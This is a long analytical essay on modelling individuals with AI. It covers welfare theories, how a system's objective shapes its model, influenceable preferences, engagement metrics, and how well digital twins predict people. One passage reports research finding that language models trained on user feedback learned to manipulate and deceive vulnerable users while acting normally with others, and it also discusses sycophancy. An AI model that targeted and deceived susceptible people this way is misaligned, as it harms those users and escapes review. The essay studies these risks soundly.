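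Desire theorists believe that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. An assistant built on this view would need a list of her aims and a way to check whether she has achieved them, not just whether she feels satisfied. If she wants an honest opinion and gets flattery, her desire is unmet even if she never finds out. Because some desires rest on mistakes, many desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were well informed. The assistant would then have to estimate those desires, which nobody can observe directly.

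According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, health, friendship and control over one's own life. An assistant would measure each item separately, for example by testing what a student can write without help. Somebody also has to choose the items and decide how much each one counts.

The theories can conflict in an ordinary case. If the assistant rewrites the student's essay for her, she is relieved and gets the mark she wanted, but she learns nothing. Ding and colleagues warn about this kind of outcome, in which AI improves a document but leaves its author with less understanding. They want a personal world model to predict goal progress, wellbeing, capability, safety, relationships and the person's control over her life, a set of targets that reads much like an objective list.

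Biswas and colleagues' signs of welfare are harder to classify. Progress towards long-term goals fits a desire theory. Stability fits none of the three theories well, since someone can be steadily miserable, and a hedonist would object to treating mood as a sign of engagement rather than welfare. The welfare requirement is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses a theory or a compromise. In some cases the choice makes no difference. For example, an assistant that kept the student awake until four in the morning to show her more advertisements would normally be bad for her under all three theories.

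### A fraudster's notebook

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster spends a year befriending a widower by telephone. He learns that the man is loneliest on Sunday evenings, becomes generous when someone mentions his late wife, and gets suspicious if anyone hurries him. The fraudster keeps a notebook of the date of each call, what he tried and how the man reacted. Before each call, he predicts the man's mood. His predictions are excellent, and he eventually empties the man's savings account.

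The fraudster's objective is directly opposed to the man's welfare, but he has a state estimate, causal knowledge and an episodic memory of the man, and these made the fraud work. Together they are a model of the man by Minsky's definition, since the fraudster can use them to answer the questions that interest him.

The fraudster might repent before taking any money, and use the same notebook to keep the man company and warn him about other swindlers. His aim would have changed completely, but every entry in the notebook would be the same. If having a model required a welfare aim, he would have acquired a model of the man when he repented, without learning anything new. The man's nephew, on the other hand, may want only the best for him and still be wrong about nearly everything he feels.

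A fraudster can learn what his victim cares about, and the knowledge would be useful to him, though many fraudsters may see their victims only as a source of money and so not really understand them. A model of a person probably has to represent her goals, because goals explain much of what people do, but a system can represent goals without pursuing them. Hou and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they use inferred goals to explain a person's behaviour and her expressed priorities to evaluate the support she gets.

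The welfare requirement therefore looks like a condition on using a model of a person rather than on having one.

### Separating the forecast from the choice

The world-model frameworks of 2026 also leave the choice of how to support a person to a separate policy. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with somebody who is exercising. A raised heart rate is an observation, a raised heart rate that is slow to recover is an event, possible fatigue is an inferred state, and even slower recovery if the person continues is a prediction. Advising the person to stop is a decision, which the prediction alone is not enough to justify.

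In their design, the policy first excludes actions that violate consent or safety rules. It then excludes any action that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Suppose the assistant makes these forecasts for the student:

| Action | Chance of finishing the essay | Expected sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Comment tonight | 65% | 6 hours |
| Comment tomorrow morning | 60% | 7.5 hours |
| Lock the laptop at midnight | 55% | 7 hours |

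On both measures, locking the laptop is worse than waiting until morning, so the policy excludes it. The forecasts don't determine which of the other two options is better, because that depends on how much she values an hour of sleep. Ding and colleagues require a selection rule that the user has approved. They also rule out trading consent or safety for more engagement or a higher average benefit.

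An example from Hou and colleagues helps to justify separating forecasts from aims. A model could make identical forecasts for two badminton players, even though one wants to complete the current exercise and the other wants to play comfortably for the whole session. The same forecasts would then support different choices, so the forecasts can't contain the aim.

The separation also lets anyone attach a different policy to the model. A company could keep the personal world model and choose whichever action keeps the student online longest. But if the objective is in a separate component, an auditor can at least find it, which is much harder when a single neural network produces both the forecasts and the actions.

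### How the objective affects the model

A defender of Biswas's requirement could reply that a system's objective determines what it represents. Hou and colleagues, for example, choose which aspects of a person to model partly by asking which ones matter for supporting her goals. A system trained only to predict the student's clicks would track her sleep only as far as it affected her clicking, and might contain nothing about whether she understands her coursework.

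This is a good reason to expect engagement-driven models to answer questions about welfare badly. But to answer them, a system only needs to predict her welfare, not pursue it. A researcher who studied how students' lives go and never intervened could collect all the relevant information, and so could the fraudster.

A system's actions change the person it models. Hou and colleagues note that support alters both the person's later state and the experience the system learns from. Even asking more questions can lead the person to report a problem more often when the problem hasn't changed.

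In an extreme case, a system could improve its forecasts by making the student more predictable. In the earlier example, the assistant estimated a 51 per cent chance that she would rewrite a draft. If that probability is correct, the expected squared error is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Suppose the assistant offers her entertaining videos every night, and she watches them 95 per cent of the time. The expected squared error for predicting whether she will watch is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A designer who rewarded the assistant only for accurate forecasts would therefore be rewarding it for distracting her with videos.

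A system that can act can therefore do harm by pursuing accuracy. It needs limits on how it may change the person it models, and concern for her welfare is an obvious source of those limits. This argument doesn't apply to a system that forecasts without influencing anyone.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a system able to tell when someone is easiest to influence could exploit her, so they call separating welfare from engagement an ethical requirement. Their argument is a strong reason to restrict deployment, but it counts against making a welfare aim part of the definition of a model, because the danger exists only if a system with a bad objective can model people well.

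### Preferences that the system can change

Designers who accept a welfare objective still have to decide which version of the person to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have caused this change by soothing her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly.

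The usual mathematical framework for training an AI system to act gives each step a reward R(s, a, s′), which depends on the situation, the action and the new situation. Carroll and colleagues write R_θ instead, where θ stands for everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If each step counts as the person evaluates it at the time, the system maximises

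Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

In one example, Bob's recommender system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any period longer than two steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time gives the highest total. Systems that maximise a user's clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

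The original Bob would want the system never to do this, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If Bob dislikes classical music until he has heard some, most people would side with the later Bob, so whose preferences should count can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

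Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Whose evaluations count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being manipulated |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
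| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's at the next moment only | Can still reward harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Those of one version that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to decide which version is correct |
| Those of every version the person could become | Can permit only doing nothing |

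Relying on a person's earlier preferences can go badly wrong, even though it seems safe. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant loyal to this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

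Designers also can't solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans. Planning only one step ahead can favour clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But planning further ahead also gives a system time to benefit from changing someone, as in Bob's case.

The last and most cautious answer in the table allows a policy only if every version of the person would expect to do at least as well under it as with no intervention. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

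The problem is most serious for desire theories of welfare, which need to specify whether the desires that count are those Bob had before the system influenced him or those he has afterward. Hedonism avoids this question, but it implies that any conversion that makes Bob happier overall is good for him. An objective list provides a fixed standard, though somebody still has to choose it.

The student could change in a similar way. If the assistant praised her drafts for a year, she might stop liking blunt feedback and start finding any criticism unbearable. Both her ratings and her stated preferences would then support more praise.

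### What a longer session means

A system could try to learn what is good for people by watching what they choose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a system to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

They model a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side makes her continue with probability p, whatever the reflective side wants. The reflective side stays interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards each is worth nothing. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. If she uses the platform at all, the expected number of items in a session is

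T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her expected net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the part containing q covers the items she wants, and the part containing p covers those she watches after she would rather have stopped.

Suppose the student's assistant offers short revision videos, with W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0. Her sessions average five videos. The designers then change the videos, and the average rises to six. At least three different changes could have caused this rise.

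| Version of the videos | Videos per session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2.5 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Worthwhile for longer (q = 5/6) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More compulsive and more useful (p = 0.5, v = 1.9) | 6 | 3.5 |

The designers can't distinguish these cases by session length. Her return visits don't distinguish them either, because in this model she returns whenever her expected net benefit is positive. The last row also shows that a more compulsive product can be better for her if it is useful enough.

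If the designers only make the videos more compulsive, her sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.71. At that point she watches an average of 7.5 videos, and her net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, she stops using the assistant, so the company would see use rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed isn't needed to explain the failure. They argue that even a little additional data can help. In this example, the designers could ask some students afterwards whether the session was worth the time. However, in their model, the reflective side's judgement is the correct measure of welfare. Someone who regrets every hour of leisure may be wrong about what is good for her, and a hedonist would also count the impulsive side's enjoyment.

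### Experiments with engagement and approval

People's engagement can differ from their stated preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm conducted in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

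Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the recent political ones (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and made readers feel angrier (0.27), but also a little happier (0.12). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So for political tweets, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

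Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about 20 per user, by stated preference. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But the hostility fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they say they want may therefore leave them with a more one-sided picture of politics.

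The audit covered a single moment for each user, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in an earlier national survey. It measured users' preferences and immediate feelings rather than how their lives went. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side after up to three months.

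Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that the algorithm promoted with people's deeper commitments. They asked 715 US users of X about their values in September and October 2024, and used a language model to label which of 19 values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 on average with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

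The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but their replies matched much less, perhaps because they were arguing. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is tentative because it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

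A model trained to win approval can learn to manipulate people, although approval may seem a safer target because people give it deliberately. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by trial and error to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

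Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. It also resembles the fraudster's case on a small scale, since the models learned to identify users they could exploit, without any training to promote users' welfare. However, distinguishing two kinds of user requires much less than modelling an individual.

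A milder result of training on approval is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. In the usual method, people compare finished answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues point out that this resembles counting only the person's evaluation at the end. The method can therefore reward anything that persuades the rater, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient information.

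Sycophancy could matter most in companion chatbots, which people use for emotional support. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which outcomes such as loneliness and problematic use depended on who the users were and how they used the chatbot. A company that tracked only average wellbeing could therefore miss harm to a minority of users, just as it would miss the targeting that Williams and Carroll found if it tracked only average approval.

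### Who decides what is good for her

An assistant that aims at the student's welfare might override her choices for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would be better off asleep and locks her laptop at midnight against her wishes. If her welfare is its only objective, her refusal matters only to the extent that it affects her welfare.

Biswas and colleagues' account of reasoning makes this worry more serious. They argue that someone who deliberates in a bad state tends to produce arguments for whatever that state already favours, and that the remedy is to change the state rather than deliberate more. There is some truth in this, as when someone is exhausted, but an assistant that followed it as a rule could dismiss any objection from the student as a product of her state. It would also influence her without engaging her reasons, much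 as the fraudster influenced the widower.

They do offer a partial safeguard, because the student's right to an explanation covers the objective of a recommendation. If the student knew that the midnight lock was meant to improve her sleep, she could reply that she cares more about the essay this week.

Another response is to count autonomy as part of welfare, as many objective-list theories of welfare do. The assistant would then have a reason not to lock the laptop, but a large enough gain in health could outweigh that reason. Ding and colleagues give autonomy more protection by treating consent as a limit on the available actions. The assistant can't lock the student's laptop without her permission, however much extra sleep it predicts she would get.

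Consent doesn't settle Alice's case, because she first agreed to the refusals and then withdrew her agreement. Respect for her autonomy could support following either instruction. A reasonable compromise would let her decide in advance how she can cancel the arrangement, for example by repeating the request a day later. This would allow for a lasting change of mind without letting a passing craving defeat her plan.

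Biswas's requirement may also be too strong for some deployed systems. A reminder service that does only what the student has asked doesn't need a theory of what is good for her, any more than an alarm clock does. A weaker condition would require a system to pursue only aims that she has accepted and can inspect and change. This would exclude the fraudster and any assistant that secretly maximised her time online.

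The weaker condition also has a gap, because an assistant could influence which aims the student accepts. One safeguard is to ask whether she would have accepted those aims before she started using the assistant and whether she accepts them now. Reminders about deadlines would probably pass this test, but a year of undeserved praise would fail, because she chose blunt feedback in September and would have refused such praise then.

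## What prediction tests show about necessity and sufficiency

Biswas and colleagues' four properties are not necessary for prediction if systems without them predict individuals well. Most of the evidence comes from digital twins, which are usually language models with a person's past answers in the prompt. Such a twin doesn't update its model of the person, has no causal diagram of their life and isn't designed to promote their welfare.

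### Twins built from interviews and surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known twins, which represent 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the latest version of the paper, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers withheld the person's own answer to each question from the model and dropped questions that overlapped with the interview.

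| Source of the prediction | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Later papers often give different figures for this study. An earlier version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported accuracy as a share of the participants' own consistency over two weeks: 83 per cent with interviews, 86 per cent with interviews and surveys, and 74 per cent with demographics. On the same scale, the latest figures are 87, 92 and 76 per cent respectively.

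Dividing a twin's accuracy by participants' own consistency makes weak predictions look strong. Always guessing the sample's most common answer scores 75 per cent on this scale, even though it uses no information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess and participants' own consistency the twin closes. Twins based on interviews close half of the gap, and those based on interviews and surveys close two-thirds.

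A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although researchers often treat the person's own consistency as an upper limit. Suppose a student answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time. Two of her answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time.

Still, 72.8 per cent is good for a system without a persistent state, an explicit causal structure or a welfare objective. The results also count against the need for episodic memory, at least for predicting attitudes. The interviews contain stories about particular events and the survey answers contain few, yet both led to the same accuracy. Park and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. It was right 72.6 per cent of the time using only demographics and survey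 answers, but unlike the twins, it had learned from other participants' answers to the target questions.

However, most of these questions concern religion, politics, family and similar subjects, where people's views change slowly. The additional information didn't help predict how participants would behave in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*. He thinks a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but is enough to get a sense of their attitudes.

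For *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 US adults more than 500 questions each over four sessions. Twins built from these answers predicted withheld answers with an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, which is 87.7 per cent of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. The study did not compare these twins with twins built only from demographics, so its figures can't show how much the other answers contributed.

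### How a guess at the average person scores well

Suppose five students rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they like blunt feedback. One program predicts 4 for everyone. Another ranks the students perfectly but always predicts one point too high. To score a prediction's accuracy, we divide its error by 6, the largest possible error, and subtract the result from 1.

| | Ratings of the five students | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real ratings |
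|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 | | |
| Same guess for everybody | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.87 | Undefined |
| Right order, one point too high | 3, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0.83 | 1 |

The program that uses no information about any of the students gets the higher score. Even random guesses would average about 0.69. Making the same guess for everyone works worst for the student who answered 2, and an unusual person like her has the most to gain from an individual model.

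*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared twins with such a guess on a large scale. People from Twin-2K-500 took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and the paper compared their responses with their twins' on 164 measures.

| What the language model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
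|---|---|---|
| More than 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost 90 per cent of the full twins' advantage over random answers came from the language model's general knowledge of how people respond. Adding the other survey answers to the demographics did not detectably change accuracy. It did help the model predict who would give higher answers than others, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

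Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personal information than Peng and colleagues did, probably in part because their test questions were closer to the information they started with. They predicted attitudes from other attitudes or from an interview on similar topics, while Peng and colleagues tested their digital twins on new topics. Kinzinger and Hartmann's result fits this explanation, since their German digital twins reached a correlation of 0.59 when built and tested on questions from the same household survey.

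The correlations in the earlier work by Park and colleagues are also hard to compare with those of Peng and colleagues, because Park and colleagues calculated them across the questions that one person answered, and Peng and colleagues across the people who answered one question. If nearly all students like holidays more than exams, predicting that each student will answer like the average student gets that order right for almost everyone, but it doesn't show which students like exams more than others do.

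### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Digital twins can also be less accurate for some people than they are on average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, language models read the posts of 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as each user. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points. But it was about 1.1 points for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest.

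A model that rated nearly everyone as very open would produce much the same pattern, because the median user in this sample scored 4.25. GPT-4 used the posts to some extent, since its average error rose to 0.58 without them. Another model, Gemma, had a slightly lower error without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49).

The study's main baseline, a random draw from the scores of a large population, had an error of 0.68. This baseline is easy to beat because, if scores follow a bell curve, a random draw has an average error about 40 per cent larger than that of always guessing the average. The study also used old models and a small sample, so its figures may understate what current models can do. Its method is still useful because separate results for unusual people show whether a system does more than assume that everyone is typical.

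A twin can reproduce the result of an experiment without predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One tested framing, the effect of describing the same choice in different ways. The framing effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the real participants and 0.94 among their twins, which is fairly close. But after subtracting the average answer for each version of the question, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.003 between the participants' answers and their twins', so the twins predicted almost none of the differences between individuals.

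The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. So success in predicting averages does not imply success in predicting individuals, or vice versa.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much these correlations would help a researcher who was short of participants. Even with unlimited twins, a correlation of ρ can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most about ρ². To make up for a missing tenth of the participants, ρ² would have to exceed 0.1, which requires a correlation above about 0.32. None of the 12 experiments had a correlation that high.

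Single answers to such questions are noisy, which limits the correlation that even an excellent model could reach. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried an easier case, where a person's party is obviously relevant: Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed each other's ratings. The best of six language models had an average correlation of 0.22, and a fuller description of each person helped some models and hurt others.

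### Centaur and people in general

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychological experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, its makers further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. This training improved the model's predictions both for people left out of the training data and for new tasks.

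To predict a choice, Centaur uses a description of the experiment and the person's earlier choices in it. It can therefore infer how somebody is playing a game without an explicit state or a causal diagram, which is evidence that neither is necessary for predicting behaviour within a session. But sessions are short and the choices come from laboratory tasks, so Centaur's success shows little about forecasting the same person's behaviour next month.

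Critics dispute whether Centaur models human thinking at all. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall strings of digits far longer than any person can hold in mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that only one particular option was correct, and Centaur often still chose the options people had chosen under the original instructions. It seems to have learned regularities in the data that don't depend on understanding the task. Such a model can predict accurately in familiar experiments and fail when the rules change.

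Kinzinger and Hartmann also report on a 2026 follow-up by Binz and colleagues, which used a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201. The additional training that turns a language model into a chat assistant made it match human behaviour less closely. Telling a chat model to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals. The proof about fixed personas would lead us to expect this when the persona contains no information about a person's particular reactions.

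### Adding rules and longer histories

If twins do badly because they lack some of the four properties, adding something like those properties should help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tried this with explicit rules. It used 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 that show a product with its price and ask whether the person would buy it. A program selected seven other survey questions whose answers helped to predict purchases. These questions measured two characteristics: restraint in spending and dislike of common brands. The program then wrote rules for when each characteristic should matter. For example, a strong dislike of common brands should make someone less likely to buy a supermarket's own chicken wings.

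Deng and colleagues tested the rules on 30 new people and 20 new products. A small language model given a person's full survey record predicted 57 per cent of the answers correctly in one session and 56 per cent in another. Given only the seven answers and the rules, it predicted 62 and 63 per cent correctly. The participants gave the same answer in both sessions 85 per cent of the time. Larger models given the full record predicted about 60 per cent correctly, which was not clearly different from the small model with the rules.

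This result mildly supports including "explicit" in Biswas's list, because a few rules that people can inspect did at least as well as a long record whose influence nobody can trace. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the rules to be causal. The same approach also produced no detectable benefit on questions about biases in reasoning.

A further analysis suggests that little of the accuracy came from information about the individual. Deng and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on the answers of 20 other people, using product features and the two characteristics. On the new people and products, it was right 68.5 per cent of the time with each person's own characteristics and 65.2 per cent of the time with those of people chosen at random. The correct characteristics therefore added only about three percentage points, and the tree was more accurate without them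 than the language model was with them.

In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), who work for a company that develops such models, used real purchase histories instead of survey answers. They wrote profiles of 1,500 of a retailer's customers, covering preferred products, price sensitivity and usual shopping times, and trained a language model to predict purchases from these profiles. The model averaged 88.7 per cent accuracy on four tasks, compared with 80.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, a general model without this training.

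The specialised model lost its advantage when the task was to tell one of a customer's real shopping trips from a decoy. GPT-5.5 was right 81.2 per cent of the time and the specialised model 68.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This task is arguably closer to modelling an individual, because a product that suits a customer in general may still not belong in a particular basket.

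Accuracy also depended heavily on how much analysis the prompt supplied. On one set of difficult purchase questions, the specialised model scored close to chance without evidence from the customer's history. It reached about 60 per cent when the prompt listed similar products the customer had bought, and 95.9 per cent when the prompt stated how similar the product was to those purchases. The model mostly relied on the stated similarity rather than working out the customer's taste from the records.

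Modecrua and colleagues' results show the value of a stored history, but they are weak evidence about episodic memory because the profile summarises purchases instead of keeping each one with its circumstances. They provide no evidence about persistent state because, as Modecrua and colleagues acknowledge, their representation of a customer does not change over time. A larger trial with 662 customers gives suggestive evidence about the causal requirement. Training on groups of similar customers improved predictions of purchases by 15.2 percentage points but predictions of responses to promotions by only 2.7. The effect of a discount was apparently harder to learn from shopping records, though nobody randomised the discounts.

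Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a record with a summary more directly. When their three language models had all the available information, each predicted better from a raw list of the person's past answers than from a written summary of those answers. Longer lists also improved predictions, but the least informative quarter of the questions added little. A system may therefore need to keep detailed records to predict well, although a survey answer is not an episode in the sense Biswas requires.

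### How much a missing state could explain

The purchase questions allow a rough check of how much the lack of persistent state matters. A twin that never changes gives the same answer in both sessions. At best, it would be right both times when the person was consistent (85 per cent of cases) and right once when the person changed (15 per cent), for an accuracy of 85 + 7.5 = 92.5 per cent. The twins with rules scored about 62 per cent, so the lack of an updated state accounts for at most 7.5 points of the roughly 38-point shortfall from a perfect score. The other 30 points or so have other causes, such as missing information about what the person likes.

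The check covers only hypothetical purchases, which probably vary less than a student's reaction to criticism. Most twin studies compare people with each other, so they can't measure how well a system predicts the differences between one person's good and bad evenings. A test of the counselling system PUMA without its state estimate came closer to measuring this, but its clients were simulated.

The twins' results therefore show that useful prediction of a person does not require all four properties. The twins also failed at some predictions, so some of the properties may still be necessary for harder ones. The results don't show whether a causal structure is necessary for choosing interventions, since predicting an answer differs from predicting what a change would do. None of the twins had a welfare objective, and nothing in the results suggests that one would have made them more accurate.

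### A system with everything on the list

A system could also have all four properties and still model its user badly. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon building an assistant for the student.

| Required property | What the assistant has |
|---|---|
| Persistent state | A mood counter, saved overnight, that rises when she uses an exclamation mark and falls when she doesn't |
| Explicit causal structure | One arrow, from reminders to finished work, with an effect of ten percentage points |
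| Episodic memory | A diary with the time, place and content of everything she reports |
| Welfare-aligned objective | An instruction to choose whatever it expects to raise her own rating of her wellbeing |

The assistant assumes that finished work makes her happier, so it sends a reminder every night. It predicts a 93 per cent chance that she will rewrite a draft when the counter is above zero, and 33 per cent otherwise. She uses exclamation marks out of politeness, regardless of how she feels.

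In the earlier example, the student rewrites on 80 per cent of rested days and 30 per cent of strained days, or about 63 per cent overall. If the counter is above zero half the time, the assistant's forecasts have an average squared error of 0.32. Always forecasting 63 per cent gives an error of 0.23, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25, so the assistant is less accurate than either constant forecast even though it has a persistent state.

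Biswas and colleagues claim only that the four properties are jointly necessary, so the example doesn't refute their claim. But it shows that a company could truthfully advertise all four and still have no useful model of anyone.

The requirement can reasonably be read to exclude the mood counter, which doesn't track anything about her and so arguably isn't an estimate of her state. But this reading adds a condition to the list. An estimate can track her state well or badly, so someone has to decide how well is enough and test whether the system achieves it. The same applies to the arrow, because reminders might not help this student, and to a diary that nothing in the system uses.

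### What the list leaves out

Accuracy for a stated purpose is the most obvious missing condition. A model of the student should at least predict her better than a guess based on the average student. If its makers claim that it tracks her changing state, it should also do better than a forecast based on her own usual behaviour. The mood counter fails this second test. Most of the twins pass the first by a small margin, and nobody has tried the second on them.

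Even an accurate system will sometimes be wrong, so it should also express how uncertain its predictions are. But a system can be calibrated with little information about the person. A program that forecasts a 63 per cent chance every evening is perfectly calibrated for this student, who rewrites on 63 per cent of evenings, but its forecasts don't distinguish the evenings when she rewrites from those when she doesn't. Useful forecasts have to be calibrated and also differ between evenings with different outcomes.

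The list also omits other people. Whether the student rewrites a draft may depend on a flatmate who makes her tea or an examiner who once humiliated her. A designer could include them in the state or the causal diagram, but the list doesn't require it. Relationships probably shouldn't be added as a fifth property, because some systems may not need them, such as one that forecasts which television programmes she will watch. But a system that forecasts her evenings will make avoidable errors without them.

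The person's own account of herself is a stronger candidate for a requirement. The student may know that she closes documents because she is ashamed of her writing, not because she is tired, and shame and tiredness call for different help. Park and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of detail matters. A one-paragraph self-description was no more useful than demographics, whereas a two-hour interview raised accuracy by nine points.

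However, people can be wrong about why they act, so a model can be accurate without agreeing with the person it represents. The student's account is better used as evidence and as a check on the model. If she rejects the assistant's conclusion about her, its designers should find out whether its forecasts or hers are better. When the assistant is going to act on that conclusion, she also deserves to be heard, whoever forecasts better.

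### Limits that lie in people's lives

A requirement of accuracy has to allow for events that nobody could have predicted. The best-known evidence comes from a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years from each child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and the family's material hardship.

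The organisers scored the predictions with R², which measures how much they improve on always guessing the average, something simple accuracy scores hide. An R² of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when guessing the average. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the winners.

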